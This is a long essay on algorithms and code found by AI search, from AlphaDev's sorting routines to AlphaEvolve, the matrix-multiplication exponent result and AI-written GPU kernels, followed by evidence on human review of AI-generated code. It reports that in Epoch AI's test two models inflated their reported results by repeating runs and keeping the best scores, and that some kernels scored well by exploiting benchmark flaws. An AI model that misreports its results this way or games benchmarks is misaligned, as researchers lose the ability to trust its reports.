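The saving depends on *b* and *c* already being in order. In *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm*, Justine Tunney (2023) ran the published fragment on its own, and it turned 3, 1, 2 into 2, 1, 3. The output was unsorted because the fragment is only part of a sorting program, not because it is wrong.

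### How AlphaDev's code reached other programmers

The evaluator checked AlphaDev's sorting programs by running them on test sequences, and Mankowitz and colleagues published exhaustive tests with the code. Exhaustive testing is practical here because a small number of patterns covers every possible input. For sort3, which sorts three numbers, there are thirteen.

Testing a sorting program on every ordering of different numbers can miss errors that appear only when some numbers are equal. *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* (Ullrich and Hack, 2024) argues that these tests are enough, but its instructions allow programs for which they are not. A program might save *c* elsewhere, then overwrite *c*'s register with *a* if *a* < *b* and with *b* if *a* > *b*, and treat the result as the smaller of the two. If *a* and *b* are equal, neither move happens and the register still holds *c*. The program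 can then turn 1, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 2, even if it sorts every set of different numbers correctly.

AlphaDev also produced a routine for decoding numbers in Google's protocol buffers, a common data format. For inputs containing a single value, it was about three times as fast as the human benchmark. The correctness reward for this routine was based on 80 inputs chosen to cover common uses, which is much weaker evidence than a test of every pattern.

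The team translated the sorting routines from assembly into C++ to make them useful to other programmers, and the maintainers of LLVM's standard C++ library accepted them after review. The translation meant that reviewers could read ordinary C++. An article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation says that DeepMind submitted the code in January 2022 and that independent vetting took two months. This was the first change to the library's sorting routines in more than a decade. For five items, the team chose a program with 43 instructions over the one with 42 because the longer program led to more efficient C++.

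The new routines were up to 70% faster for sequences of five items, but only about 1.7% faster for sequences of more than 250,000. Short routines do only part of the work in sorting a long sequence, which explains much of the difference.

Removing one copy instruction can't explain a gain of 70%. Mankowitz and colleagues attribute the gain both to that and to removing branches, the points where a program jumps to one place or another. A processor predicts which way a branch will go and loses time when the prediction is wrong. Removing branches was probably the main factor. In a benchmark by Ullrich and Hack, a human-written routine with ordinary if statements took 27.7 milliseconds to sort a large set of three-item inputs. A human-written version that the compiler could turn into branch-free code took 6.6 milliseconds, and AlphaDev's took 6.7. People already knew how to remove branches, and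 the human benchmarks for sorting exactly three, four or five items had none. So most of the gain for users probably came from a known technique that the library had not been using.

### How much did AlphaDev add?

AlphaDev saved only one instruction out of 18, and it isn't clear that its 17-instruction program beats the best human code. Mankowitz and colleagues reported that a search of about 10^32 programs, shortened by ruling out many of them, had proved that nothing shorter than 17 instructions could sort three items. Neri (2023) then presented two shorter handwritten programs in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, one with 14 instructions that uses a loop and one with 15 that uses a lookup table and no branches. Ullrich and Hack repeated the search with only moves, comparisons and conditional moves, and confirmed AlphaDev's minimum. The proof therefore seems to hold for that small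 set of instructions, but not for all the instructions the processor has.

The evidence on speed is mixed. Neri also wrote a plain C++ version, which compiled to 18 instructions and ran 7% to 29% faster than AlphaDev's program on his machines. He thought somebody had very likely written it before. In Ullrich and Hack's benchmark, AlphaDev's program was slightly faster than Neri's when each ran by itself, but slower when each was part of a larger sorting program. Tunney found that her own sorting function ran about 7% faster without any of these short routines. The results clearly depend on the machine and the surrounding program, so the general claim that AlphaDev's program sorts three items faster than the best human code is too strong.

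Ullrich and Hack also found that the search didn't need a neural network. With shortcuts designed for sorting, a notebook computer found a shortest three-item program in 97 milliseconds, compared with a reported six minutes for AlphaDev on far more hardware. They then found all 5,602 of the shortest programs. In one speed test, AlphaDev's program ranked 1,494th, behind a human-written one. For four items, they proved that the standard human method was already as short as possible with these instructions.

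Soon after the announcement, there were unconfirmed reports that a general chatbot had found the same saving. One reply is that starting from the human program is much easier than starting from nothing, as AlphaDev did. The AlphaDev team's experiments support this. A version of AlphaDev built around a random search like STOKE's failed to find the shortest programs from scratch. When it started from a nearly optimal program, it matched the original on all three fixed-length tasks and used less computing power.

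That reply defends AlphaDev as a search method, but it doesn't support the claim that people would not have found the saving, because people had the human-written program too. In the version Tunney shows, they could have found it by deleting each of the 18 instructions in turn and running the tests. Programmers may have missed the saving for years simply because few looked for it.

A better defence of AlphaDev is that its method applies widely. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia, Armando Solar-Lezama said that its power came from learning to write efficient programs from a reward alone, without example programs. The tasks with a varying number of items support this more strongly than the shorter three-item program does. These tasks need programs with branches, so the shortest program isn't always the fastest. AlphaDev's programs were 4% to 6% faster than the human benchmarks. It tried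 at most 12 million programs to find them, while the random search tried up to 31 trillion.

The human benchmark for sorting up to four items checks how many there are and calls a separate routine for each number. AlphaDev's program sorts the first three and then, if there is a fourth, inserts it in the right place. Mankowitz and colleagues fairly call this a completely different approach from the benchmark's. But the idea is familiar, because people often sort a hand of cards by inserting each new card among those already sorted.

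### Circuits found by search

A patient reader can trace any of these programs, because the processor's manual describes what each instruction does. That isn't always possible when a search works directly on physical hardware. Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used a chip whose small logic cells can be reconnected by software. He wanted a circuit to output one voltage for a 1 kHz tone and another for a 10 kHz tone. The circuit could use 100 cells but no clock or outside components. Each cell reacted within a few billionths of a second, while the tones repeated every thousandth or ten-thousandth of a second, and many people thought the task was impossible.

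A string of 1,800 bits described each circuit. Thompson started with 50 random strings, loaded each one onto the real chip and measured the difference between the circuit's average output voltages for the two tones. The computer produced each new generation by combining strings, favoring the best ones, and flipping a few bits. No circuit in the first generation could do any part of the task. By about generation 4,100, the best one did it without visible errors. The whole run took two to three weeks.

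To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held their outputs constant and checked whether the circuit still worked. It did with all but 32 of them held constant. Some of those 32 had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet holding them constant made the circuit worse. Thompson suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which. The chip's makers had designed the cells to work as on-off logic, and the circuit was using physical effects they had not intended.

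The circuit also depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. It worked across the temperature range of the search, which spanned about 10°C, but made errors when the chip was hotter or colder. When Thompson moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, and restoring perfect performance took another 100 generations of evolution.

Of all these examples, this one is arguably the best case of a design that is both unexpected and hard to understand. It is less certain that it was better than human work. Thompson thought a human designer would have needed much more of the chip, but admitted that a genius might prove him wrong. Engineers also have good reasons to avoid such effects, since they usually want a design to work on every chip of the same type.

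Nvidia's PrefixRL uses reinforcement learning to design arithmetic circuits such as adders, with a reward for meeting timing requirements while using little space and power. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, called the results "bizarre" and said they were 20% to 30% better than human designs, according to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*. One 64-bit adder took up 25% less space than an equivalent from standard design tools. Those tools also produce circuits automatically, so the evidence that PrefixRL beats human designers is mainly Dally's statement.

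The name refers to prefix adders, which save time by working out carries for groups of digits and then combining the groups. The rule for combining neighbouring groups is associative, just as (2 + 3) + 4 equals 2 + (3 + 4). Every valid grouping therefore gives the same carries, though the circuits differ in size and speed. An engineer can prove that a strange grouping adds correctly even if they can't explain why it performs so well.

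## Programs and algorithms found with language models

Because a language model has already learned what working code looks like, a search that uses one can tackle longer programs and harder problems than AlphaDev's search, which started from scratch. But it is harder to judge how far the results go beyond the human work the model learned from.

### FunSearch and the cap set problem

Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023), in *FunSearch*, described what they called the first discovery made with a language model on a challenging open problem in science or mathematics. The problem concerns cap sets, which are defined on a grid where every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2. Three points form a line if, in each coordinate, their values are all the same or all different. A cap set is a set of points that contains no such line. In two dimensions the grid has nine points, and the largest cap set has four. In eight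 dimensions the grid has 3^8 = 6,561 points and 2^6,561 possible sets, so nobody can try them all.

FunSearch used Google's PaLM 2 model to write a short function that gives each point a priority. A fixed, human-written program then added points in order from highest priority to lowest, skipping any that would complete a line. Any function that ran therefore produced a valid cap set, and the evaluator only had to count its points. One function produced a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the largest previously known set had 496. Fawzi and Romera Paredes describe their results as the largest increase in cap set size in 20 years.

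*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) points out that only 4 of 140 runs found the record set. At that rate, it would take about 104 runs to have a 95% chance of at least one success. Peran and colleagues regard this as a reproducibility problem, and it does make it hard to predict how the method would do on another problem. The low success rate doesn't weaken the result itself, because a computer can confirm that the set is valid. For any two points, exactly one other point completes a line, so the computer only has to check 130,816 pairs.

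Fawzi and Romera Paredes also say that people can read FunSearch's programs and learn from them. The search favours short programs, and each one shows how to build a cap set instead of just listing its points. Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician who worked with the team, said he learned something from studying the programs. Better evidence is that the team then noticed symmetries in the code of some high-scoring programs, used them to restate the problem, and got even better solutions.

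The cap set result beat the best human work, and nobody had made a comparable advance in the previous 20 years, which is some evidence that people would not have found it soon. People can still understand the code, however.

### Beating contest teams

Few of these results can be compared with those of a clearly defined group of people. *Amplifying human performance in combinatorial competitive programming* is an exception, because Veličković, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) applied FunSearch to old problems from Google's Hash Code programming contest. In the contest, teams of two to four people had four hours to write programs for tasks such as scheduling, where even the best competitors don't know the optimal answer.

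For each of the contest's eight online qualifying rounds, the researchers wrote a program that builds a solution one step at a time. They gave it a very simple rule for choosing the next step, and FunSearch evolved a better one. The programs never reached the top 1% of teams with the simple rules, but with the evolved rules they reached it in all eight rounds and beat the winning team's score in five.

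The full searches took longer than the contest allowed, so Veličković and colleagues also recorded the results after two hours of searching, which would have left a team two hours to write the rest of the program. These results would have qualified for the final in all but two rounds. The system tried about 10,500 programs on average in those two hours, far more than a team could write.

The programs clearly did better than most of the thousands of teams in the comparison, but those teams had only four hours. The result is therefore weak evidence of what the best teams could have written in a month. The approach was also unsurprising, since top teams in this contest usually wrote the same kind of rules by hand.

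### AlphaEvolve at work inside Google

FunSearch evolved one short function at a time. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, applies the same loop of proposing and evaluating code to much longer programs. According to Peran and colleagues, a fast version of Google's Gemini model proposes most of the changes, and a more capable version handles those where quality matters most.

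Google uses one of AlphaEvolve's programs to assign jobs to machines in its data centres. Each job needs some processor capacity and some memory, and when a machine runs out of one, whatever is left of the other goes to waste. Let *c* be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and *m* the share of its free memory. The rule gives the machine this score:

score = −(*c* + *m* + *c*/*m* + *m*/*c*)

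A higher score is better. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room. The sum of the last two is smallest, at 2, when *c* = *m*, so they favour machines where the job would use up both resources at the same rate. Google DeepMind reported that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity.

The formula is better than the rule Google's engineers had been using, and at Google's scale 0.7% is a lot of computing. But an engineer can understand it in a minute, and balancing the two resources is an obvious aim. A person might never have written these exact four terms, but would probably have explained the idea behind them the same way.

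AlphaEvolve also made a matrix multiplication kernel used in training Gemini 23% faster. A kernel is a short, heavily tuned program that runs one operation on a graphics processor or similar chip. AlphaEvolve found better rules for dividing large matrices into pieces that suit the chip. Engineers had written such rules by hand, so it improved on experts' work in an area they already knew was worth tuning. Outsiders can't easily repeat either result, because both depend on Google's own systems.

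### Who first needed only 48 multiplications?

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The ordinary method needs 64, because each of the 16 entries in the answer is a sum of four products. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49. Google DeepMind described the reduction to 48 as the first improvement on that count in 56 years.

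Some readers replied that people had been able to do it with 48 since 1968. In that year Shmuel Winograd published a trick based on this identity:

*x*₁*y*₁ + *x*₂*y*₂ = (*x*₁ + *y*₂)(*x*₂ + *y*₁) − *x*₁*x*₂ − *y*₁*y*₂

Here the *x*s come from a row of the first matrix and the *y*s from a column of the second. The product *x*₁*x*₂ depends only on the row and *y*₁*y*₂ only on the column, so a program can calculate each once and reuse it. For 4×4 matrices, the 16 entries need two products each, which makes 32. The four rows and four columns also need two each, which adds 16, for a total of 48. Abraham Waksman reduced this to 46 in 1970.

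AlphaEvolve therefore did not set a record for matrices of ordinary or complex numbers. But Winograd's identity requires *y*₂*x*₂ to equal *x*₂*y*₂, which is true of numbers but generally false of matrices, so his method fails when the entries are themselves blocks. Strassen's method and AlphaEvolve's never swap the order of a product, so a program can apply them to blocks, then to blocks within those blocks, and so on. For a matrix with 4^*k* rows, AlphaEvolve's method takes 48^*k* multiplications and Strassen's takes 49^*k*. The number of multiplications grows as the number of rows raised to a power of about 2.79 for AlphaEvolve's method and 2.81 for Strassen's.

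AlphaEvolve's method is therefore probably the best known one for 4×4 matrices that also works on blocks. This is a narrower result than many people thought. Methods already existed in which the number of multiplications grows more slowly as matrices become very large. A method with fewer than 49 multiplications was also not a great surprise, because AlphaTensor, an earlier Google DeepMind system, had found one with 47 in 2022 for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0.

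### Ten records for $28

A search like AlphaEvolve's no longer needs a large company's computers. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) describes a search that ran overnight on a home computer, using about 400 lines of Python, with Claude Fable 5.1 proposing the programs. The task was to fit a given number of circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The system beat 10 records on Packomania, a website that has collected such packings since 1998, and the model cost $27.72 to use. A separate program checked that no circles overlapped, and Packomania accepted the results.

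The simple program that the search started from beat all ten records before the model had proposed anything. The sum of the radii rose by a total of 2.59 across the ten sizes, and the model's proposals can account for at most 0.59 of that, or less than a quarter.

The old records were also easy to beat, as a few of them show:

| Number of circles | Old record | New record |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 5.164 | 5.289 |
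| 102 | 5.055 | 5.318 |
| 103 | 5.086 | 5.345 |
| 105 | 5.126 | 5.401 |
| 106 | 5.152 | 5.429 |

The old records for 102, 103, 105 and 106 circles were all lower than the one for 101. Anyone could have beaten those four by adding tiny circles to the gaps in the 101-circle packing. The system only matched the records for 26 and 32 circles, two sizes that AlphaEvolve's developers had also worked on.

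The model proposed sensible improvements, such as starting from a hexagonal pattern, or removing badly placed circles and reinserting them in new holes. Sander thinks a human expert would recognize several of these ideas as sound, which suggests that an expert could have had them. The result is good evidence that this kind of search now takes few resources, but it does little to show that the search goes beyond what people would have conceived.

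### Matrix multiplication with exponent 9/4

In autumn 2026, AI systems made progress on problems that experts had worked on for decades. These results are algorithms on paper, not code that anyone would run.

One of them settles how fast matrix multiplication can become in principle. The ordinary method for multiplying two *n*×*n* matrices takes about *n*^3 operations. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the smallest power of *n* that any method can get arbitrarily close to. Strassen showed that it is at most about 2.81, and decades of further work had lowered that bound to about 2.371 by 2024. The exponent can't be below 2, because the answer has *n*^2 entries. Many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

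*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains how OpenAI's systems proved in two parts that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, or 2.25. On October 2, OpenAI released a proof that 9/4 is achievable for complex numbers, using Strassen's theory for comparing tensors, the arrays of numbers that describe operations such as matrix multiplication. On November 24, it released a 111-page proof that no method can do better.

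The second proof is by contradiction. If some algorithm beat 9/4 by a fixed margin, it could be used repeatedly to shrink a certain kind of network, which tests whether the words in a list are all different. But a separate argument shows that these networks can't be smaller than a certain size. The repeated shrinking would eventually pass that limit, so no such algorithm can exist.

The evidence that this result goes beyond what people would have conceived is much stronger than for the circle packings. Specialists had been trying to lower the exponent for more than fifty years, but progress had stalled well above 2.25, and many of them expected a different answer.

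Experts were also able to understand this unexpected method quickly. Rafael Pass soon gave an independent proof that 9/4 is achievable, and Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam extended it to every field, meaning every number system with the usual rules of arithmetic. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) followed on October 27, less than four weeks after OpenAI's proof. All of these researchers already knew the answer, so they did not rediscover it independently.

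None of this makes real programs faster, as Maier notes. An exponent describes how the number of operations grows as matrices get larger without limit, and it ignores constant factors. Suppose, for illustration, that a new method needs a billion times *n*^2.25 operations, while the ordinary one needs 2*n*^3. The new method then needs fewer operations only when the matrices have more than about 4 × 10^11 rows, which is too large for any computer to store.

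The lower limit is equally uninformative about small matrices. OpenAI proved that multiplying two *n*×*n* matrices takes at least *n*^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. For 4×4 matrices, that means at least 12, far below the 46 or 48 that known methods need, so someone might still find a better method for that size.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

An even more extreme example concerns 3-SAT, a standard computer science problem. The task is to find out whether some choice of true or false values for a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. With *n* variables there are 2^*n* choices. Known methods were faster than trying them all, but their running time still grew like 2^*cn* for some constant *c*. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that no method can avoid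 this kind of growth.

On October 26, 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a proof that the hypothesis is false, as Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports. Both companies checked their proofs in Lean, a proof checker. OpenAI's algorithm counts all the choices that satisfy the conditions. According to Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026), the running time in the Lean proof is at most a modest factor times 2 to the power of

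O(*n* × (log log *n*)^2 / √(log *n*))

The O( ) stands for an unspecified constant factor. The fraction that multiplies *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, which the hypothesis ruled out, but it shrinks extremely slowly. With natural logarithms and a constant factor of 1, it stays below 1 only once *n* is larger than about 10^2,390. Voss reports that Anthropic estimated its own algorithm becomes faster than trying every choice at more than 10^10,000 variables. The observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms, so nobody could write down such an input.

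Neither algorithm meets the working definition of a program that exceeds what people would have conceived, because both perform worse than existing programs on every input anyone could give them. As mathematical ideas, though, they have among the best claims so far to exceeding what people would have conceived. The experts' prediction had been public for 27 years, and hundreds of papers had relied on it. Not everyone who uses a hypothesis believes it, but many people would have had a strong reason to notice a way around this one.

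It is still unclear how much of the method is new and how much comes from earlier human work. Three leading complexity theorists, Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams, began examining OpenAI's proof soon after the announcement.

Algorithms like these can cause more alarm than their practical use warrants. In late November, rumours spread that Anthropic had found a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break much of the internet's encryption. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the actual algorithm attacks an encryption method that is not widely used, and that it would need a quantum computer with more quantum bits than there are atoms in the known universe.

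### Kernels that engineers can't explain

Companies constantly run kernels written by AI, but outsiders rarely see the code. *AI Now Writing Code That Humans Can't Even Understand* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes an interview with Jordan Nanos of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who described OpenAI engineers scrolling through one of these kernels with him. The kernel was for MLA, a technique from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that reduces the memory a language model needs while it runs. Nanos said the engineers knew a great deal about the hardware and the concepts but had no idea what the kernel did, even line by line. He added that the AI tested its own kernels and that they were correct and fast.

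This is one witness's impression of what other people understood. Nanos did not say how long the engineers had spent on the code or whether they had tried to understand it. Even a good engineer can be lost when first reading a kernel that someone else tuned by hand. Tangermann cites a similar but more general remark by Jeremy Nixon, who founded a company that makes software for optimizing chips and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

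If Nanos is right, the kernel is useful code that is hard to understand. His account doesn't show that the kernel's approach was unexpected. DeepSeek's researchers had designed MLA, so people knew what the kernel was supposed to calculate, but they didn't understand how the code arranged the work on the chip. He also doesn't compare it with the best human-written kernel.

Anthropic told investors in a presentation that Claude Mythos Preview had prepared AMD's MI355X chip to process prompts for one of the company's models in about three days, compared with 6 to 12 months for the usual approach. Claude wrote or adapted almost 100% of the kernels for this work, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*. 新浪网's *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (2026) adds that a note in the presentation limited the claim to prompt processing for a single model, so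 it did not cover training or the rest of what a model does to produce an answer.

In an earlier account that sounded broader, Tom Brown, an Anthropic executive, told an AMD conference that one engineer had set Claude to work and left it running over a weekend. By Monday, according to 李 in *一周末打通AMD全套适配*, a chart showed that the model's performance on the new chips had kept rising. Performance reached a usable level, but neither account compares it with what AMD's own specialists could have achieved.

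Doing months of work in three days is very valuable, but it is different from writing something that people would not have thought of. Moving a model to a new chip mostly means making known operations run well on it. Anthropic was trying to sell shares at the time, so its choice of comparison deserves some caution. Reported speeds for AI-written kernels in general also deserve caution, because some kernels have scored well by exploiting flaws in their benchmarks.

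### A test with a slow and noisy evaluator

The research group Epoch AI tested something closer to open-ended invention by asking two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to devise a better way of training language models (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The standard for comparison was SDPO, a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on SDPO. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time for experiments and no internet access.

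On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But the method also slowed training, and for equal training time the figure was 15%. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying methods the model already had access to. Owen and Bye report that Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models reported better results than they had achieved. They repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best scores, although their own records show they recognized that this would inflate the results. Training is partly random, so some runs score higher by luck. The best of ten runs of a useless method will score about 1.5 standard deviations above the average.

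SDPO was a demanding comparison because it was a published success, and most human researchers with the same budget would probably not have invented anything as good. The two models did not match this human idea on the task, but the test doesn't show that they were worse than a typical researcher.

Implementing the idea was also difficult. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably learned about SDPO in training, but neither fully matched the original result. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several failed experiments.

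### Why the evaluator matters so much

Peran and colleagues observe that the successes in this field come mostly from problems with fast and reliable evaluators. Speed matters because most proposals fail. Counting the points in a cap set takes a moment, and the contest programs could go through 10,500 versions in two hours. If one training experiment takes 10 hours of processor time, 3,000 hours allow only 300 experiments.

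An evaluator's accuracy matters even more when good programs are rare. Suppose one in a million proposals is a real improvement, and the evaluator wrongly accepts one in a thousand of the others. After a million proposals, it will have accepted about 1,000 bad programs along with the good one. Searching longer doesn't help, because the number of accepted bad programs grows just as fast as the number of good ones. An evaluator that never accepts a bad program can pick out the single good one, which is why 136 failed runs did so little harm to FunSearch.

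Partial credit also helps, as it did for STOKE. A cap set with one more point gets a higher score, and the contest gave credit for every improvement in a schedule. Veličković and colleagues say that most of their best rules took at least 10 to 30 successive improvements. An evaluator that only marks answers right or wrong gives no such guidance, so the model has to reach a correct answer by its own reasoning. A proof checker mostly works this way, but it is very reliable, which helps explain why models have had so much success in mathematics.

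Even a perfect evaluator can only check solutions to the problem it is given. Peran and colleagues describe a test in which models had to turn a retailer's planning problem into equations for a standard solver. The solver found a valid solution to DeepSeek-V3.2's equations 91.1% of the time, but the equations described the right problem only 0.5% of the time. Newer models may do much better, but the solver can't detect this kind of mistake because it has no access to what the retailer wanted.

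## What human reviewers can establish by reading code

A person who reads a program can often notice that it solves the wrong problem, which an evaluator can't. Most organizations still rely on human readers. In a 2026 survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by the publisher LeadDev, 82% said developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that*). CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review tools, sponsored the survey.

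### Reading a change

Suppose an online shop collects delivery prices from three couriers and wants to list them with the cheapest first. A coding agent adds the sort3 function and uses it like this:

```
p1, p2, p3 = sort3(price["A"], price["B"], price["C"])
show("A", p1)
show("B", p2)
show("C", p3)
```

A reviewer usually begins by working out what the change is for, which here is to show customers, in order, which courier charges which price. The reviewer then follows the logic and sees that sort3 sorts the three prices correctly but leaves the names where they were. If A charges 9, B charges 5 and C charges 7, the page will show A at 5, B at 7 and C at 9, and all three are wrong. Every test of sort3 still passes, because the function does what its specification requires.

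The reviewer also compares the code with patterns they know. An experienced Python programmer would expect the built-in sorting function, which can order the couriers by price and keep each name with its price. This would make sort3 unnecessary and would also work with a fourth courier.

The hardest part of reviewing code is noticing what it leaves out. If a courier sends no quote, its price may be Python's empty value, None, and comparing None with a number stops the program with an error. Nothing in the four lines shows that a quote could be missing, so the reviewer has to know that couriers sometimes fail to answer, or think to ask.

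Reviewers can follow the logic from little more than the code itself, but for the rest they need to know the shop and its other software. They usually have some of this knowledge. In Chen and Stratton's latest data, people who already knew the code carried out 82.8% of reviews, according to Woodruff (2026) in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

### Volume, unfamiliarity and missing explanation

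AI can make reviewing harder by producing more code than people can read, by using an approach the reader doesn't know, or by leaving nobody who can explain the change. Any of these can happen without the others. Renaming a function in 300 files creates a lot to read, but the change is easy to understand. Massalin's sign function is four instructions long, but most programmers would find its method strange. A one-line change that raises a time limit from 30 to 60 seconds is short and familiar, but a reviewer can't judge it without finding out why 30 was too low.

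Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, studied all of these problems at a large multinational software company. They interviewed 24 developers, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads, then surveyed a random sample of the company's other reviewers and received 2,590 usable responses. The table gives some of the results. Its last two columns compare the present with the time before AI-assisted coding, and respondents not counted in either column reported no change.

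| Problem | Met it at least half the time | More often than before | Less often than before |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| I reviewed less thoroughly than I wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The code broke the project's conventions | 33% | 33% | 34% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |
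| The description lacked needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| The code repeated something that already existed | 27% | 39% | 26% |
| The change was unimportant or unnecessary | 26% | 38% | 25% |

Only about 9% of the people who received the survey responded, and frustrated reviewers may have been more likely to respond. Each comparison with the past also relies on about 240 to 320 people's memories of what reviewing used to be like. The reported change in broken conventions is not statistically significant, and the changes in repeated and unnecessary code fall just short of the usual threshold.

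### Too much to read

The clearest change in the table is in the size of code changes. Meta's records, which don't rely on anyone's memory, show the same trend. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of significant lines in the average change rose by 105.9% in a year, while the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. It attributes more than 80% of the rise in changes per developer to AI agents. If both figures apply to the same changes, the amount of code per developer roughly tripled. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, though the paper doesn't give the size of the drop. In some large groups, thousands of changes were waiting.

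Most companies have seen less growth than this. The November 2026 version of Chen and Stratton's study follows 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026. According to Woodruff, firms that adopted coding agents produced 44% more lines of code and 35.7% more pull requests, so the average pull request grew by only about 6%. Yet the time from submission to approval rose by 56.1%. Pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and the review took 58.5% longer.

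The larger number of pull requests can explain the longer wait, but neither their number nor their size explains why reviewers left 38.6% more comments on each one. The code may have been worse when it was submitted, as Chen and Stratton assume in their economic model, or reviewers may have found it harder to follow. These data can't separate the two explanations.

The evidence is less clear on whether people now review code less carefully. Faros AI's data showed more merges without any review, and many of the developers in the table say they are less thorough than they would like to be. But in Chen and Stratton's data, firms moved effort from writing code to reviewing it. Coding labour fell by an estimated 22.7% and review labour rose by 43.4%, while the number of bug reports per developer did not change significantly. After reading the study, Woodruff withdrew his claim, made a few days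 earlier, that most teams were turning review into a rubber stamp.

Both can be true, since a reviewer can spend more hours on reviews and still give each change too little attention. Woodruff also notes that firms paying for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that bug reports are a poor guide to serious failures in live systems.

### Everyday AI-written code looks familiar

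OpenAI's engineers reportedly could not follow one of their own AI-written kernels, but most AI-written code is much easier to understand. If anything, language models seem to be making code more conventional.

*code_transformed* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers about a million files from 22,074 GitHub repositories that accompany research papers. Between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, the share of Python function names in snake case, which joins lower-case words with underscores, rose from 40.7% to 49.8%. Names also became longer. Language models favour both snake case and longer names, and in one example a model renamed a variable from `ml` to `max_length`. But some of these trends began before the models were in wide use, and the study did not measure how much of the code AI had written, so it doesn't show how much of the change AI caused.

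Snake case is Python's standard style for function names, and most readers will find `max_length` clearer than `ml`. *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* (2026) found that, across several languages, repositories with signs of AI use had longer names and more often used the function-naming style already common in their language.

Code with conventional names could still use unusual methods. Xu and colleagues examined methods using problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site that labels each problem with the expected algorithms, such as binary search. They checked whether the models mentioned those labels in their written reasoning. When GPT-4.1 wrote C or C++ solutions from scratch, it mentioned at least one expected algorithm on 38% of problems and at least one unlisted algorithm on 50%. The other five models mentioned expected algorithms less often.

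These figures are weak evidence that the models solve problems in unexpected ways. A model can use binary search without naming it, or mention another algorithm only to reject it. Some labels, such as "implementation" and "math", don't describe a particular method. Xu and colleagues suspect that the models relied on a small number of mainstream algorithms, which would make their code more predictable.

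The study also compared the wording of the solutions, using a scale on which 1 means the same mix of words. Models working from scratch scored between 0.21 and 0.32 against a human solution. It is unclear whether these scores are low, because the study doesn't report how similar two human solutions are to each other, and different variable names alone can lower the score. Models given the human solution first scored between 0.50 and 0.85. Coding agents usually work on existing projects, so they too have human code to imitate.

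AI-written code is also fairly ordinary in content. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared more than 500,000 samples in Python and Java. The AI-written code was generally simpler and more repetitive than the human code. It also contained more unused parts, more leftover debugging code and more high-risk security flaws, so code that looks familiar can still be poor. This study and the one by Xu and colleagues used models that are now old, but the more recent survey by Newman and colleagues still found no clear rise in unconventional code.

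Ordinary code can still be wrong for a particular project. Developers told Newman and colleagues that many older code bases mix current patterns with ones the team is trying to abandon, and that AI can't always tell which to copy. One developer worked in a repository with at least 22,000 projects, where an AI system could easily miss how a project already did something.

Familiarity also depends on the reader. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, Zi, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 32 students who had taken one introductory course using Python. Each student worked on five functions written by Code Llama, an older model. For three inputs to each function, they predicted what it should return according to its description, and then what the code would actually return. Out of 160 attempts, students got all three predictions right 95 times for the description and 52 times for the code.

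Half of the functions were faulty, and the students did much worse on those. One was supposed to reverse each word in a list and then sort the list, so "cat" and "dog" should become "god" and "tac". The faulty version reversed each word again at the end and returned "dog" and "cat". Of the 32 students, 29 gave the output they expected from the description at least once when the code returned something else. They seem to have assumed that the code did what they thought it was meant to do.

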